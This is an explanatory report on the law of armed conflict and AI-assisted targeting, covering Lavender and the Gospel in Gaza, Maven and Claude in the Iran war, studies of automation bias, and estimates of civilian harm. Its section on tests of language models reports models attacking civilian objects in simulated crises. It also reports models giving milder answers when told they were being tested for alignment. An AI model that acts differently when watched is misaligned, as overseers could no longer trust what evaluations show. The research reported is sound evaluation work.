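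Jamming is the better argument against constant control. Where an enemy can cut radio links, a drone that needs a person's approval for each attack is useless just when soldiers depend on it. This defeats proposals for real-time supervision in every case, which Sri Lanka came close to demanding, but not the positions of the ICRC and Norway, which do not ask for constant direct control. Limits on area, duration and target type still work without a link because the crew enters them before launch.

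The army still has to decide what the drone does when the link fails. If it always shuts down, the enemy can protect every radar with a jammer. If it carries on for the full two hours, nobody can tell it that the situation has changed. A compromise is to let it continue for a few minutes, but only inside a smaller area that the crew has recently checked and only against objects that are military by nature. China told the GGE that some small systems already deactivate themselves when they lose their connection, so at least the shutdown option is technically possible. The officer at dawn had to choose this setting before the drone took off, and it was probably the most important decision of the day.

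## Checking targets that AI proposes

A decision-support system leaves the attack to a person, so the 2026 elements do not cover it and the ordinary rules of IHL apply. For example, a program might score every adult in a district on how likely they are to fight for an armed group, and give an officer a name with a score of 87. The officer may not approve an attack on the score alone if there is a practicable way to find out more.

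### What the officer has to establish

According to Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, the Article 57 duty to do everything feasible to verify a target is probably also customary law in both civil wars and wars between states. The CCW's protocol on mines defines feasible precautions as those practicable in the circumstances, taking account of humanitarian and military considerations. An officer under fire may have a minute to verify a target, but one who plans to bomb a house next week has time to ask another agency, listen to recorded calls or send a drone. Software does not lower this standard and may raise it by making more checks feasible, such as reading a file that opens in ten seconds.

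The score measures how closely someone's contacts, movements and phone habits match those of known fighters, but the legal question is whether the person belongs to an armed group's fighting forces or is taking a direct part in hostilities. A clerk or police officer who works for an armed group that also governs may have much the same contacts as a fighter.

Wolf divides verification into stages. Someone decides which class of people the army may lawfully attack, someone chooses a method for sorting people, and someone selects the features that count as suspicious. The program then puts individuals into the class, and the army has to find them. The officer who receives a name usually sees only the result. Wolf argues that armed forces must take precautions at every stage, not only when the officer reviews the name.

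If doubt remains about whether a person is a civilian, Article 50 requires the attacker to treat them as one. The Protocol does not specify how much doubt is enough, and the United Kingdom declared on ratifying it that the doubt must be substantial. When a program scores people as possible targets, whoever sets the cut-off decides how much doubt the army will tolerate about thousands of people at once, so that choice deserves at least as much legal scrutiny as any single strike.

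Verification also goes out of date. If the man with the score of 87 surrenders, or turns out to have given his phone to his brother, the attacker must cancel the strike. Someone therefore has to keep checking the target after the strike is approved and be able to reach the pilot.

An approval is a check only if the officer could have discovered that the program was wrong. An officer who sees just a name, a score and a button cannot do this, however conscientious they are. They need evidence that the program did not supply, time to read it, and superiors who accept a refusal. Even then, the review may come too late. War on the Rocks (2026) points out that AI can narrow a commander's options before the commander knows there was a choice, and nobody can compare a target with alternatives that the software filtered out.

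### Few fighters, many wrong names

Suppose a district has 10,000 adults, of whom 200 are fighters. A tool that flags 90 per cent of the fighters and 1 per cent of the civilians will list 180 fighters and 98 civilians. Its maker could truthfully advertise that it classified 98.8 per cent of the adults correctly, yet more than a third of the people on the list are civilians.

| Tool and check | Fighters listed | Civilians listed | Share of names that are wrong |
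|---|---|---|---|
| Tool flags 1% of civilians | 180 | 98 | 35% |
| Tool flags 10% of civilians | 180 | 980 | 84% |
| First tool, then a reviewer removes all women | 180 | 49 | 21% |
| First tool, then an independent source confirms 90% of fighters and 10% of civilians | 162 | 10 | 6% |

The third row is based on the assumption that all the fighters are men and half of the wrongly listed civilians are women. Removing the women takes seconds and corrects some errors, but it leaves every wrongly listed civilian man on the list. Checking against an independent source works far better, although it also removes 18 real fighters. The source must be truly independent, because one that relies on the same phone records as the tool will tend to confirm the same mistakes.

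The result also depends on how many fighters there are. In a district of the same size with only 20 fighters, the first tool would list 18 of them and about 100 civilians. If an army kills or drives out most of the fighters, civilians will therefore make up a larger share of its lists, even though the software has not changed.

### Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza

Israel has acknowledged using the Gospel, a system that proposes buildings, tunnels and other sites as targets. In November 2023 the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) announced that the system had helped them bomb 12,000 targets in Gaza, according to a December 2024 *Washington Post* investigation reprinted in the NZ Herald. A former chief of staff said that analysts used to produce 50 new targets in Gaza a year, and that the machine produced 100 a day.

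Lavender, which concerns people, is much more disputed. Most of the allegations come from +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), for which six Israeli intelligence officers spoke anonymously. They said that Lavender rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 and at its peak marked 37,000 people as suspected militants. About two weeks into the war, staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that 90 per cent had links to Hamas. The army then allowed officers to adopt the lists without examining the underlying intelligence. A senior officer, B., said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, just long enough to make sure the target was a man, and that he had "zero added value as a human".

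The IDF rejected this account in a reply to the *Guardian*. It said it has no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. It called the software a database for cross-referencing intelligence, "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". It added that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently.

The *Washington Post* interviewed more than a dozen people, and its findings partly support each side. Reviews took between three minutes and five hours, and an officer had to sign off on every recommendation. But when the war began, the army reduced the human intelligence required to confirm a Lavender prediction from two pieces to one. One soldier said that poorly trained troops sometimes attacked people with no corroboration at all, and another person said that at times the only requirement was that the target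 be male. Three people also described Lavender as scoring how likely each person was to be a militant, which is hard to reconcile with the army's denial.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) cites the *Post* in calling the early reports of seconds-long reviews "likely incorrect". The longer times are evidence that not every review took 20 seconds, but they don't rule out reviews that short in some units in some weeks. The same investigation also reports the male-only check.

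The two accounts can both be partly true, because a directive may require an independent examination that a hurried unit skips. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the London defence institute RUSI, notes that outsiders cannot fully test the claims without access to the systems, but judges that Israel used AI more for speed than for accuracy. Another RUSI article says that military lawyers must sign off on every target, whether a person or a machine proposed it. Their review depends on the information in the file they receive. According to the *Post*, the daily intelligence reports for senior commanders did not identify which findings came from algorithms.

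The reported 90 per cent is the share of listed names that were correct, whereas the 90 per cent in the invented district was the share of fighters that the tool found. If a tenth of the 37,000 names were wrong, the list contained 3,700 people with no link to Hamas's fighters. No source says that the army attacked everyone on the list, so 3,700 is not an estimate of deaths.

The true share of errors may have been higher than the sample indicated. The sample tested whether people were affiliated with Hamas, and one source said that the training data loosely counted civil defence workers as operatives. B. said that officers lowered the cut-off score on days when targets ran out, and that broader definitions of an operative brought in police and civil defence staff. A result of 90 per cent at one cut-off does not show how accurate the system was at a lower one. Other errors occurred because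 a phone had changed hands or a person shared a name with a militant. Strikes sometimes hit a house when the intended target was not inside, because officers had not checked again in real time. Human Rights Watch (2024) also found that four digital tools used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

One of the intelligence officers defended the practice by saying that war leaves no time to investigate every junior militant. This argument about feasibility carries weight when the target is a rocket crew about to fire, but much less when the target is a man asleep at home and the army has chosen the hour and could wait a day. B. argued instead that he trusted a statistical method more than a soldier who had just lost a friend. He may have been right about the soldier, and that is a reason to consult the score, but an army that knows one name in ten is wrong still has to look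 for the wrong names if it has any practicable way of doing so.

### Maven and Claude in the Iran war

The United States began striking Iran on 28 February 2026 and hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* by CSIS, a Washington think tank. CSIS says this is ten times what was possible before Maven. Experts cited by RTÉ say the scale was roughly twice that of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck by American forces in 38 days, or about 340 a day.

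Maven, built by the company Palantir, puts satellite images, drone video, radar signals and intercepted communications on one map. Computer-vision models mark possible targets, and the operator can compare weapons, order a strike and watch the result on the same screen.

Accounts differ on what Anthropic's model Claude contributed. InternetUA's *Росія і США спільно саботують конвенцію щодо військового ШІ* (2026), a summary of *Washington Post* reporting, says the American military used the chatbot to identify nearly 1,000 targets on the first day. Earlier reports, as The Decoder summarises them, credit the Maven system as a whole with suggesting hundreds of targets with coordinates and priorities, recommending weapons, and using automated reasoning to assess the legal grounds for a strike. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) disputes that Claude itself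 recommends targets and describes it as an interface that coordinates Maven's other models. It adds that parts of Maven are older than large language models such as Claude.

Defense One's description seems more plausible for detecting objects in images. The difference matters less for verification, because a chatbot that leaves a doubt out of its summary can mislead a reviewer as badly as a model that picks the wrong building. The figure of nearly 1,000 does not separate targets that software found first from those that analysts had listed years earlier.

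*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the region, as writing in March that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot". His assurance doesn't cover what information those people review or how long they spend on it. Defense One argues that Maven let officers select targets faster than they could validate the data, and cites the strike on a girls' school in Minab. Officials attributed that strike to human error rather than to new technology.

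Reviewing targets at this pace is hard because there is little time for each one. If ten reviewers divide 1,000 proposed targets between them and each work 12 hours, they have an average of 7.2 minutes per target. Spending an hour on each of 100 difficult targets would leave only 80 seconds for each of the other 900. Spending half an hour on every target would require 42 reviewers working the same hours.

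But the time budget is too pessimistic for targets that analysts have already examined. American planners prepare databases of possible targets and lists of protected sites in advance, so a reviewer of one of these targets mainly needs to confirm that nothing has changed. Seven minutes and a recent image may be enough to confirm that a site still holds an air-defence radar, but not nearly enough to investigate a man whose phone contacts look suspicious.

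### Experiments on automation bias

Military personnel can show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite reasons to doubt it. They can also show the reverse, algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than their own judgement.

In 2022 Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to tell friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft, with advice said to come from an AI or a human analyst. In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier sample. Participants learned to recognise the aircraft by their wings and tails. They then saw pictures for seven or ten seconds, gave an answer, received advice and could change their answer. The advice was randomly right or wrong.

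In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the AI's advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer from the AI in 3.9 per cent of trials and the public in 9.0 per cent. These are percentages of all trials in those rounds, including those in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the cadets followed it about 8 per cent of the time and the public about 18 per cent, according to the paper's statistical model.

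Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which probably overstates their distrust. The cadets' figure is based on 516 trials, about as many as they would have completed in all the easy rounds with AI advice. The "rejections" therefore seem to include cases where people had already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

The cadets could check the advice against the picture in front of them, which a targeting officer given only a score and a name often cannot do. They were also students earning a few bonus marks, and no one would die if they were wrong.

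The largest military study is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky. According to the abstract, quoted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), they built a replica of a real targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the system, especially if many civilians were at risk. More detailed information closed the gap. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky says the team found no evidence of automation bias, but stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations.

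This is good evidence against the common assumption that soldiers trust machines more than people, but weaker evidence that they would catch a machine's mistakes. A soldier can be warier of software than of a colleague and still approve too many of the strikes that each proposes.

Civilian research also suggests that expertise reduces automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. It was much weaker or absent where experts did tasks from their own work, and strongest among paid online participants with little reason to care. However, an older review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people make more such errors with a consistently accurate tool than with an erratic one. B.'s account fits that finding, since he said his unit stopped making fuller checks after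 Lavender had been right most of the time.

None of these experiments tested what happens when officers are ordered to trust the machine. If superiors tell officers to treat a list as approved, the officers may pass wrong names even if they have no bias toward the machine. Kahn and colleagues also distinguish such failures from bias and attribute them to decisions at the top of the organisation. According to +972 Magazine, this is what happened with Lavender. If so, training the officers to be more sceptical would not have solved the problem.

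### How the tools could improve verification

CSIS quotes Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first led Maven, as saying that analysts previously spent about 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. In a ten-hour shift, that leaves 18 minutes for analysis. If software halved the gathering time and the number of targets stayed the same, the analyst would have more than five hours for analysis. Maven drew on 179 data sources in the region in 2024, and a reviewer who sees them on one map may notice a contradiction they would have missed on separate terminals.

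People also make terrible mistakes without AI. In 1988 the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions without loss of rigour, and the IDF told the *Washington Post* that its tools had reduced harm to civilians and made targeting more accurate. Neither gives error rates from before and after the tools were introduced. In exercises, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a celebrated targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. This is far more efficient, but it leaves far fewer people to notice an error. The case for these tools is strongest when an army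 spends some of the time they save on checking targets.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

No treaty prescribes specific safeguards for target lists, and the GGE dropped a provision on human review of AI-identified targets in September. The American-led Political Declaration asks governments to train personnel to reduce automation bias. The West Point results are consistent with the idea that training helps, though the cadets differed from the public in other ways.

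The best-supported remedy is to check each target against an independent source. In the invented district, adding one such source cut the share of wrong names from 35 to 6 per cent. A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that the most effective designs make people engage critically with an output and verify it independently. Israel used to require two human sources, but the army relaxed that rule just when the number of targets rose.

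The evidence on displaying uncertainty is mixed. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of trials when the adviser was described as well tested and in 4.6 per cent when it was described as still in training, while comparable members of the public hardly reacted to the difference. This shows that cadets notice such information, but the labels were unrelated to whether the advice was right, so it doesn't show that the information makes them more accurate. Explanations made Israeli personnel more willing to accept the system's recommendations, which helps only if the recommendations are good, and Romeo and Conti warn that simplistic or very demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust. Confidence scores can also be badly wrong, as in the US Air Force's missile-recognition program. A more useful display would show the officer how many of the last 100 people with a score of 87 turned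 out to be fighters.

A minimum review time is easy to enforce, but its effect is hard to evaluate. In the scored rounds of Kahn and colleagues' experiment, participants had at most ten seconds with each picture, so the results cannot show what ten minutes would achieve. A reviewer with nothing new to read will just wait until the time is up. The rule makes most sense when reviewers also have a second source, because it guarantees them time to consult that source.

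An army could require officers to log which evidence, apart from the tool's output, supports each target. Officers can copy and paste such reasons, and experiments support the practice only indirectly, if at all. But logs let supervisors audit reviewers in a way that no other measure does. If one name in ten is wrong and a reviewer approves 100 names in a row, about ten of those people are probably civilians, and a supervisor can see that the reviewer is not catching errors. Airport security services also test their screeners by inserting fake images of weapons. An army could do the same with names that it knows to be wrong, as long as it removes them before anyone plans a strike.

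Caps on tempo address a problem that better checking cannot solve. IHL permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them, and armies have often held back partly because they could not find or process more targets. Shereshevsky argues that a tool producing 50 targets a day, where people once found 100 a year, removes that restraint even if every target is lawful. He and Yuval Shany have discussed allowing AI-assisted strikes only against high-value targets, among other limits. Shereshevsky presents his argument about restraint as theory and leaves open whether armies in a bitter war would destroy much less without the software.

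A more modest cap would tie the number of strikes to the number of reviewers. If each target takes half an hour to review, ten people can approve at most 240 in a 12-hour day, and the rest have to wait. Commanders will rightly object that a mobile missile launcher may move or fire before it is reviewed, so the cap needs an exception for urgent threats. Few of the junior militants whom the Israeli officers described bombing in their homes would have fallen under that exception.

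## Weighing expected harm to civilians

After confirming that a target is lawful, a commander must still decide whether to attack it. If an armed group stores 40 rockets on the ground floor of a three-storey house with families living upstairs, the rockets make the house a military objective. The families are still civilians, so the commander has to apply the proportionality rule.

The commander first estimates the harm, which includes deaths, injuries and damage to civilian property. Gillard (2018), in *Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities*, counts infrastructure that provides essential services as civilian property. The commander then states the military advantage, which has to be "concrete and direct". Destroying 40 rockets that the group could fire this week meets that test, but a general hope of weakening enemy morale does not.

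There is usually more than one way to attack. These figures are invented:

| Way of attacking | Expected civilian deaths | Rockets destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| One-tonne bomb in the evening | 12 | 40 |
| Small bomb in the evening | 5 | 40 |
| Small bomb at midday, when most residents are out | 2 | 40 |
| Warning first, then a small bomb | 0 | 25, because fighters carry some away |

If the midday strike is feasible, Article 57 rules out both evening strikes, because they would kill more people for the same result. This holds even if a court would not have called 12 deaths excessive. An article in Just Security calls precautions "the more protective rule on the battlefield". Here they reduce the expected deaths from 12 to two before anyone weighs civilian lives against the rockets.

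The commander must then decide two questions that no calculation can answer: whether two deaths would be excessive in relation to destroying 40 rockets, and whether the circumstances permit a warning that would probably save both people but spare 15 of the rockets.

### What the law leaves to the commander

The Geneva Conventions and the rest of IHL set no threshold for acceptable civilian deaths, as the Arab Reform Initiative's *Data, Decisions, and Death* points out. A single number would have to cover both stopping a missile about to hit a city and killing a sentry asleep at home. Any number high enough to allow the attacks that most people would think justified in the first case would also permit killing an appalling number of the sentry's neighbours.

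Lawyers ask what a reasonable commander would have decided with the information available. In 2000, a committee advising the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal thought that a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander would probably weigh lives and military advantage differently, and it chose the "reasonable military commander" as its standard. Two such commanders could disagree about whether destroying 40 rockets justifies five civilian deaths, but neither would accept 50 deaths to destroy one rifle. Clearly excessive attacks are therefore unlawful, while a wide range of less clear cases remains a matter of judgement.

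The standard also requires commanders to make reasonable use of the information they can get. A commander who ignores an available drone feed cannot plead ignorance of what it showed. Human Rights Watch similarly argues that an army cannot use lack of time as an excuse if it deliberately shortened the time for assessing civilian harm.

### Estimating the harm

Armed forces call the first step collateral damage estimation. An analyst marks the aim point, and software draws the area in which the weapon's blast and fragments could do harm. The analyst lists the civilian buildings in that area and tries other bombs, fuses and angles of attack to shrink the area. If buildings remain inside, the analyst estimates how many people are in them, traditionally from tables of population density by building type and time of day.

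AI could improve assessments of expected harm to civilians. It can estimate occupancy from recent images and phone signals, run blast models for hundreds of combinations of weapon and angle, and suggest the combination expected to do the least harm. Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, which campaigns to reduce civilian casualties, thinks AI could help armed forces improve their record and wants people to remain accountable, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*

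Estimates of how many people are in a building can easily be badly wrong. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), a *New York Times* investigation, describes the model that Israeli officers routinely used in Gaza. The army divided the territory into 620 sectors and estimated what share of residents had stayed in each by comparing phone and Wi-Fi use with pre-war levels. Officers then typically assumed that people had left each building at the same rate as the surrounding neighbourhood.

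On 16 November 2023 Israel hit the Malaka family's house on the edge of Gaza City. The army said it was aiming at a tunnel. Sixteen people had lived in the house before the war. If four fifths of the neighbourhood had left, the model would have estimated that about three people were inside. There were 52, because dozens of relatives had moved in, and two surviving brothers counted at least 42 dead. Phone reception had also failed across Gaza several hours earlier. Heavy bombing cuts off phones and drives families to crowd together, so a model of this kind is likely to be least accurate during heavy bombing, which is when an army uses it most. American special operations officers repeatedly warned their Israeli counterparts about the model. The army's statement to the newspaper did not address questions about it.

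Estimates also go out of date, as target identifications do. Another strike that November came seven hours after officers had last checked where the target, a money changer, was and who was with him. He had already left, and the bomb killed two women.

Blast models can fail too. Before an American-led coalition bombed a car-bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq, the estimate listed a shed as the only civilian structure at risk, according to The Intercept (2022). The explosives inside the factory then blew up and devastated the neighbourhood. The chief of targets wrote that "secondary effects are impossible to estimate with any level of accuracy". The size of such an explosion may be impossible to estimate, but the explosion itself is foreseeable, and an analyst can at least report that the true figure may be far higher. The invented table has the same flaw, because the small bomb may kill as many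 people as the large one if the 40 rockets explode.

An army that chooses targets using estimates of how many civilians are present can underestimate the deaths it will cause, even if the estimates are right on average. Suppose 100 houses each hold ten civilians, and software reports five people in half of the houses and 15 in the others. An army that accepts up to ten deaths per strike will bomb only the 50 houses with low estimates. If everyone inside dies, the strikes will kill 500 civilians when the army expected 250 deaths.

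Armies could find such errors by comparing their estimates with the deaths they later count, but they have seldom done so. A 2010 study for the American Joint Staff recommended such comparisons. Eight years later, a follow-up found that the American process "has never been calibrated with real world data", according to the trade newspaper Defense Daily. Eleven Israeli officers told the *New York Times* that the army rarely tried to count dead civilians, even when it reviewed a strike. The public evidence therefore consists mostly of single strikes, such as those on Hawija and the Malaka house. Journalists investigate the worst cases, so this evidence shows that large errors happen but not how often they do.

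### Casualty limits in American and Israeli practice

The law sets no numerical threshold for civilian deaths, but armies have set their own. American forces fighting Islamic State in Iraq and Syria used a "non-combatant casualty cut-off value". Defense Daily explains that if a strike was likely to kill more non-combatants than this number, the strike commander had to ask a higher authority, in some cases the defence secretary or the president. The number determined who had to approve a strike, but a strike on either side of it could be lawful or disproportionate. The Pentagon removed the cut-off from its doctrine in 2018.

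For Gaza, Kingsley reports these limits:

| Date | Civilians whom officers could put at risk |
|---|---|
| Before October 2023 | Often none; sometimes up to five; rarely ten or more |
| 7 October 2023 | Up to 20 per strike, on a mid-ranking officer's authority |
| 8 October 2023 | Up to 500 a day in total |
| Two days later | No daily total |
| 5 November 2023 | More than ten only with special permission, for low-ranking militants who posed no imminent threat |
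| Late January 2024 | More than ten only with special permission, except for the most senior Hamas commanders |

Senior commanders also approved a few strikes on Hamas leaders that they knew would endanger more than 100 civilians. Sources for +972 Magazine's earlier report on Lavender, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, gave similar figures of 15 or 20 civilians for a junior operative and more than 100 for a battalion or brigade commander. Lattimer (2023), in *Assessing Israel's Approach to Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities in Gaza*, had already concluded from a strike on Jabalia that Israel tolerated several times as many civilian casualties as the United States had in its war against Islamic State.

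The Israeli army acknowledged its rules of engagement had changed, but said it had "consistently been employing means and methods that adhere to the rules of law". It called the conflict unprecedented and pointed to Hamas's tunnels and its practice of hiding among civilians. A senior officer said Israel believed it faced an existential threat. According to Ynetnews, the officer added that Israel had to carry out thousands of strikes quickly, so senior commanders could no longer approve each one.

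That explains why mid-ranking officers received the authority, but not why the limit was 20. The targets they could attack included lookouts and money changers, and it is hard to see what advantage from killing a lookout could justify 20 civilian deaths. The order did not make every strike under the limit unlawful, because the officer still had to judge each one. But officers may treat a limit as an allowance. In +972 Magazine's *'We killed a little boy, but it was within the rules'*, former Israeli intelligence soldiers recall superiors telling them that the army could approve the deaths of non-combatants in advance, as long as an operation killed no more than a certain number.

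The daily total of 500 civilians was similarly ambiguous. Israeli officials described it as a precaution to restrict the number of strikes, but Michael Schmitt, a legal scholar at West Point, said mid-ranking officers might read it as a quota. At 20 civilians per strike, the total would have allowed 25 strikes a day.

### Whether software can make the comparison

Many lawyers argue that software can estimate deaths but cannot decide whether they are excessive, because that is a value judgement. Engineers can check an occupancy estimate by counting the people in a building, but they have no similar way to check a claim that two civilian deaths are too many for destroying 40 rockets. A model trained on commanders' past decisions would learn to imitate them, including any that were unlawful.

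One reply is that people can make the value judgement in advance. A commander could instruct the software to reject any strike on the rocket store that is expected to kill more than two civilians. Rules of engagement already work much like this. Fixed rules are also more consistent than tired or angry officers, who may value the same lives differently from one day to the next. *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation*, a chapter published by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, argues that AI is already making targeting law more mechanical and objective.

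A preset limit on expected civilian deaths can be used to reject strikes but not to approve them, because the military value of a target changes during the day. Destroying a rocket store has high value if an armed group is about to fire the rockets, and almost none if fighters have moved them or a ceasefire has begun. A limit of two deaths that was reasonable in the morning may be far too high by noon. If the software only rejects strikes above the limit, a person still judges the rest. If it also approves everything below the limit, nobody compares the expected deaths with the current military advantage. A limit of zero is an exception if the estimate is right, since an attack with no expected civilian harm cannot be disproportionate.

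### Tests of language models

Researchers have begun to test how language models make such choices. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 direct countries through 90 simulated crises in three regions. All three models attacked civilian objects, with breach rates of between 16.7 and 66.7 per cent. Llama averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini 0.90, so an army's choice of supplier may affect how much harm civilians suffer. The average simulated death toll the models accepted rose from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in later ones, so a commander who judged them by their opening moves would have underestimated the deaths they later accepted.

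These were ordinary commercial models that newer ones have surpassed, and Drinkall does not claim to predict how versions adapted for military use would behave. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) summarises an earlier experiment in which five models controlled eight imaginary countries for 14 days, choosing from 27 actions. All five were prone to sudden escalation, some of it nuclear, and the researchers found no predictable pattern.

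In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 more recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The prompts gave low or high values for the chance of success, domestic support, civilian victims, military victims and economic cost. The average rating was 20.7. When Chupilkin added one sentence telling the models that they were "tested for alignment with human values", all 20 models gave lower ratings and the average fell to 7.3.

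The sentence also changed the models' apparent priorities. The chance of success had the largest effect on 17 of the 20 models without the sentence, while civilian victims had the largest effect on 12 with it. This was mainly because success and public support counted for less, and there was no clear evidence that civilian victims counted for more across the models as a group.

Starting a war is a different decision from approving a strike, and one cannot tell from the terms "low" and "high" how a model would treat two deaths compared with 20. The result still matters to reviewers of such systems because a model that behaves well in an obvious test may apply different priorities in use. Reviewers should therefore also test it with prompts that look like ordinary staff work.

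### When every strike is lawful

The proportionality rule applies to each attack separately. If an army expects each strike to kill two civilians, and those deaths are not excessive compared with the military advantage it expects from the strike, it can carry out ten or 100 such strikes a day without breaking the rule.

| Strikes a day | Expected deaths per strike | Expected deaths a day |
|---|---|---|
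| 10 | 2 | 20 |
| 100 | 2 | 200 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 20 |

Software that makes strikes ten times as frequent would have to cut deaths per strike by 90 per cent to keep daily deaths at 20.

Carrying out 100 strikes can bring more military advantage and sometimes end a war sooner. But the advantage per strike tends to fall as an army moves from targeting commanders to targeting lookouts, so officers who reassess it honestly should accept fewer civilian deaths for each later target. A fixed limit of 20 deaths per strike allows as many for a lookout as for a commander.

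Figures from Somalia illustrate how the number of strikes affects civilian deaths. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) compares the two years before and after Project Maven's image-recognition software arrived there in December 2017. The monitoring group Airwars recorded 64 alleged American strikes and at least 25 civilian deaths in the first period, and 153 strikes and at least 79 deaths in the second. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. Of the 54 additional deaths, roughly 35 correspond to the larger number of strikes and 19 to more deaths per strike.

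These figures are weak evidence about the effect of AI itself, because President Trump had loosened the rules for strikes in part of Somalia shortly before Maven arrived, and the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used the software. They are still evidence against the claim that Maven made the campaign safer for civilians overall.

No treaty or political declaration on military AI sets a ceiling on total civilian deaths. Even the limit on engagements in the GGE's December draft would have applied only to a single autonomous weapon. Some general rules apply beyond a single strike. The United Kingdom and other states declared, when they ratified Additional Protocol I, that they would judge the military advantage of an attack considered as a whole. An army that adds up the advantages of a coordinated wave of strikes in this way should add up the civilian deaths too. The duty of constant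 care covers military operations in general, so a commander who learns that estimates of civilian harm are consistently too low has to change the method. The law of self-defence also requires a state's overall use of force to be proportionate, although lawyers disagree about how far that restrains a war already under way.

None of these rules specifies when an army must stop. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026) points out that no American rule requires a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave civilian harm, even though Maven supported almost all the American strikes in Iran. A simple rule could require an army that expected 20 deaths from ten strikes but counted 60 to suspend similar strikes until it knows why. Someone would have to count the deaths, and outsiders would need the results to check whether the army followed the rule. According to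 *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026), the American command for Africa has announced at least 104 strikes in Somalia in 2026, but it stopped publishing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025.

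## Protecting power, water, hospitals and data centres

Bombing a power station may kill nobody that night and still kill hospital patients three days later. A planner who wants to attack infrastructure therefore has more to work out than one who wants to destroy a rocket store, and should take the questions in this order:

1. Does the object have special protection, as hospitals, water supplies, dams and nuclear power stations do?
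2. Does it meet both parts of the military-objective test today?
3. Which part of it does?
4. What do civilians lose if it stops working, and for how long?

If the answer to the second question is no, an attack is unlawful and the planner doesn't need to go further. If it is yes, the last two answers determine how the force may attack and whether the civilian harm would be excessive.

### What has special protection

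| Object | Rule | When an attack may still be lawful |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital | No attack | The enemy uses it for harmful acts outside its medical work and ignores a warning |
| Food, crops, drinking-water works | No attack meant to deny people their sustenance | They supply only enemy forces, or directly support military action and their loss would not starve civilians or force them to leave |
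| Dam, dyke, nuclear power station | No attack that could release water or radiation and cause severe civilian losses | It gives regular, significant and direct support to military operations, and only an attack can end that support |

The Geneva Conventions, which bind every state, protect hospitals. The other two rules in the table are in Articles 54 and 56 of Additional Protocol I, so states outside the Protocol can dispute their details. Schools are not in the table because they have only the ordinary protection of civilian objects, including the presumption, in case of doubt, that they are not being used to support military action.

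In August 2025 Israel struck Nasser Hospital in southern Gaza, killing at least 20 people, five of them journalists. The army said its troops were aiming at a camera that Hamas used to watch them. If so, the camera might have been a lawful target, but Israel would normally have had to warn the hospital and give it time to remove the camera.

Article 54 also forbids making water supplies "useless", which can be done without bombing them. In March 2025 Israel cut the power line to a desalination plant in Gaza, and the plant's output fell sharply. The article's examples of protected objects do not include electricity, but they are not exhaustive, so a lawyer can argue that the article covers a power line feeding a town's only water pumps.

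American and Israeli strikes hit multiple oil depots and a desalination plant in Iran within the first three weeks of the war, Sara Hossein, chair of a UN fact-finding mission, told the Human Rights Council (UN Geneva, *HRC 61*, 2026). By July both sides were hitting water-treatment works and desalination plants, according to *Иран нанес удар по дата-центру Amazon в Бахрейне* (Карташов, 2026), though this is weak evidence because it comes from a Russian state newspaper. Several Gulf states get most of their drinking water from desalination plants and have no rivers to use instead.

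### Both parts of the test, and objects with two uses

An object can meet the first part of the test, an effective contribution to military action, without meeting the second, a definite military advantage. A bridge may contribute through its location, and a hotel through its purpose if an army has arranged to use it as a barracks next week. But if the army that needed the bridge has already surrendered, destroying the bridge offers no military advantage, so the attack fails the second part.

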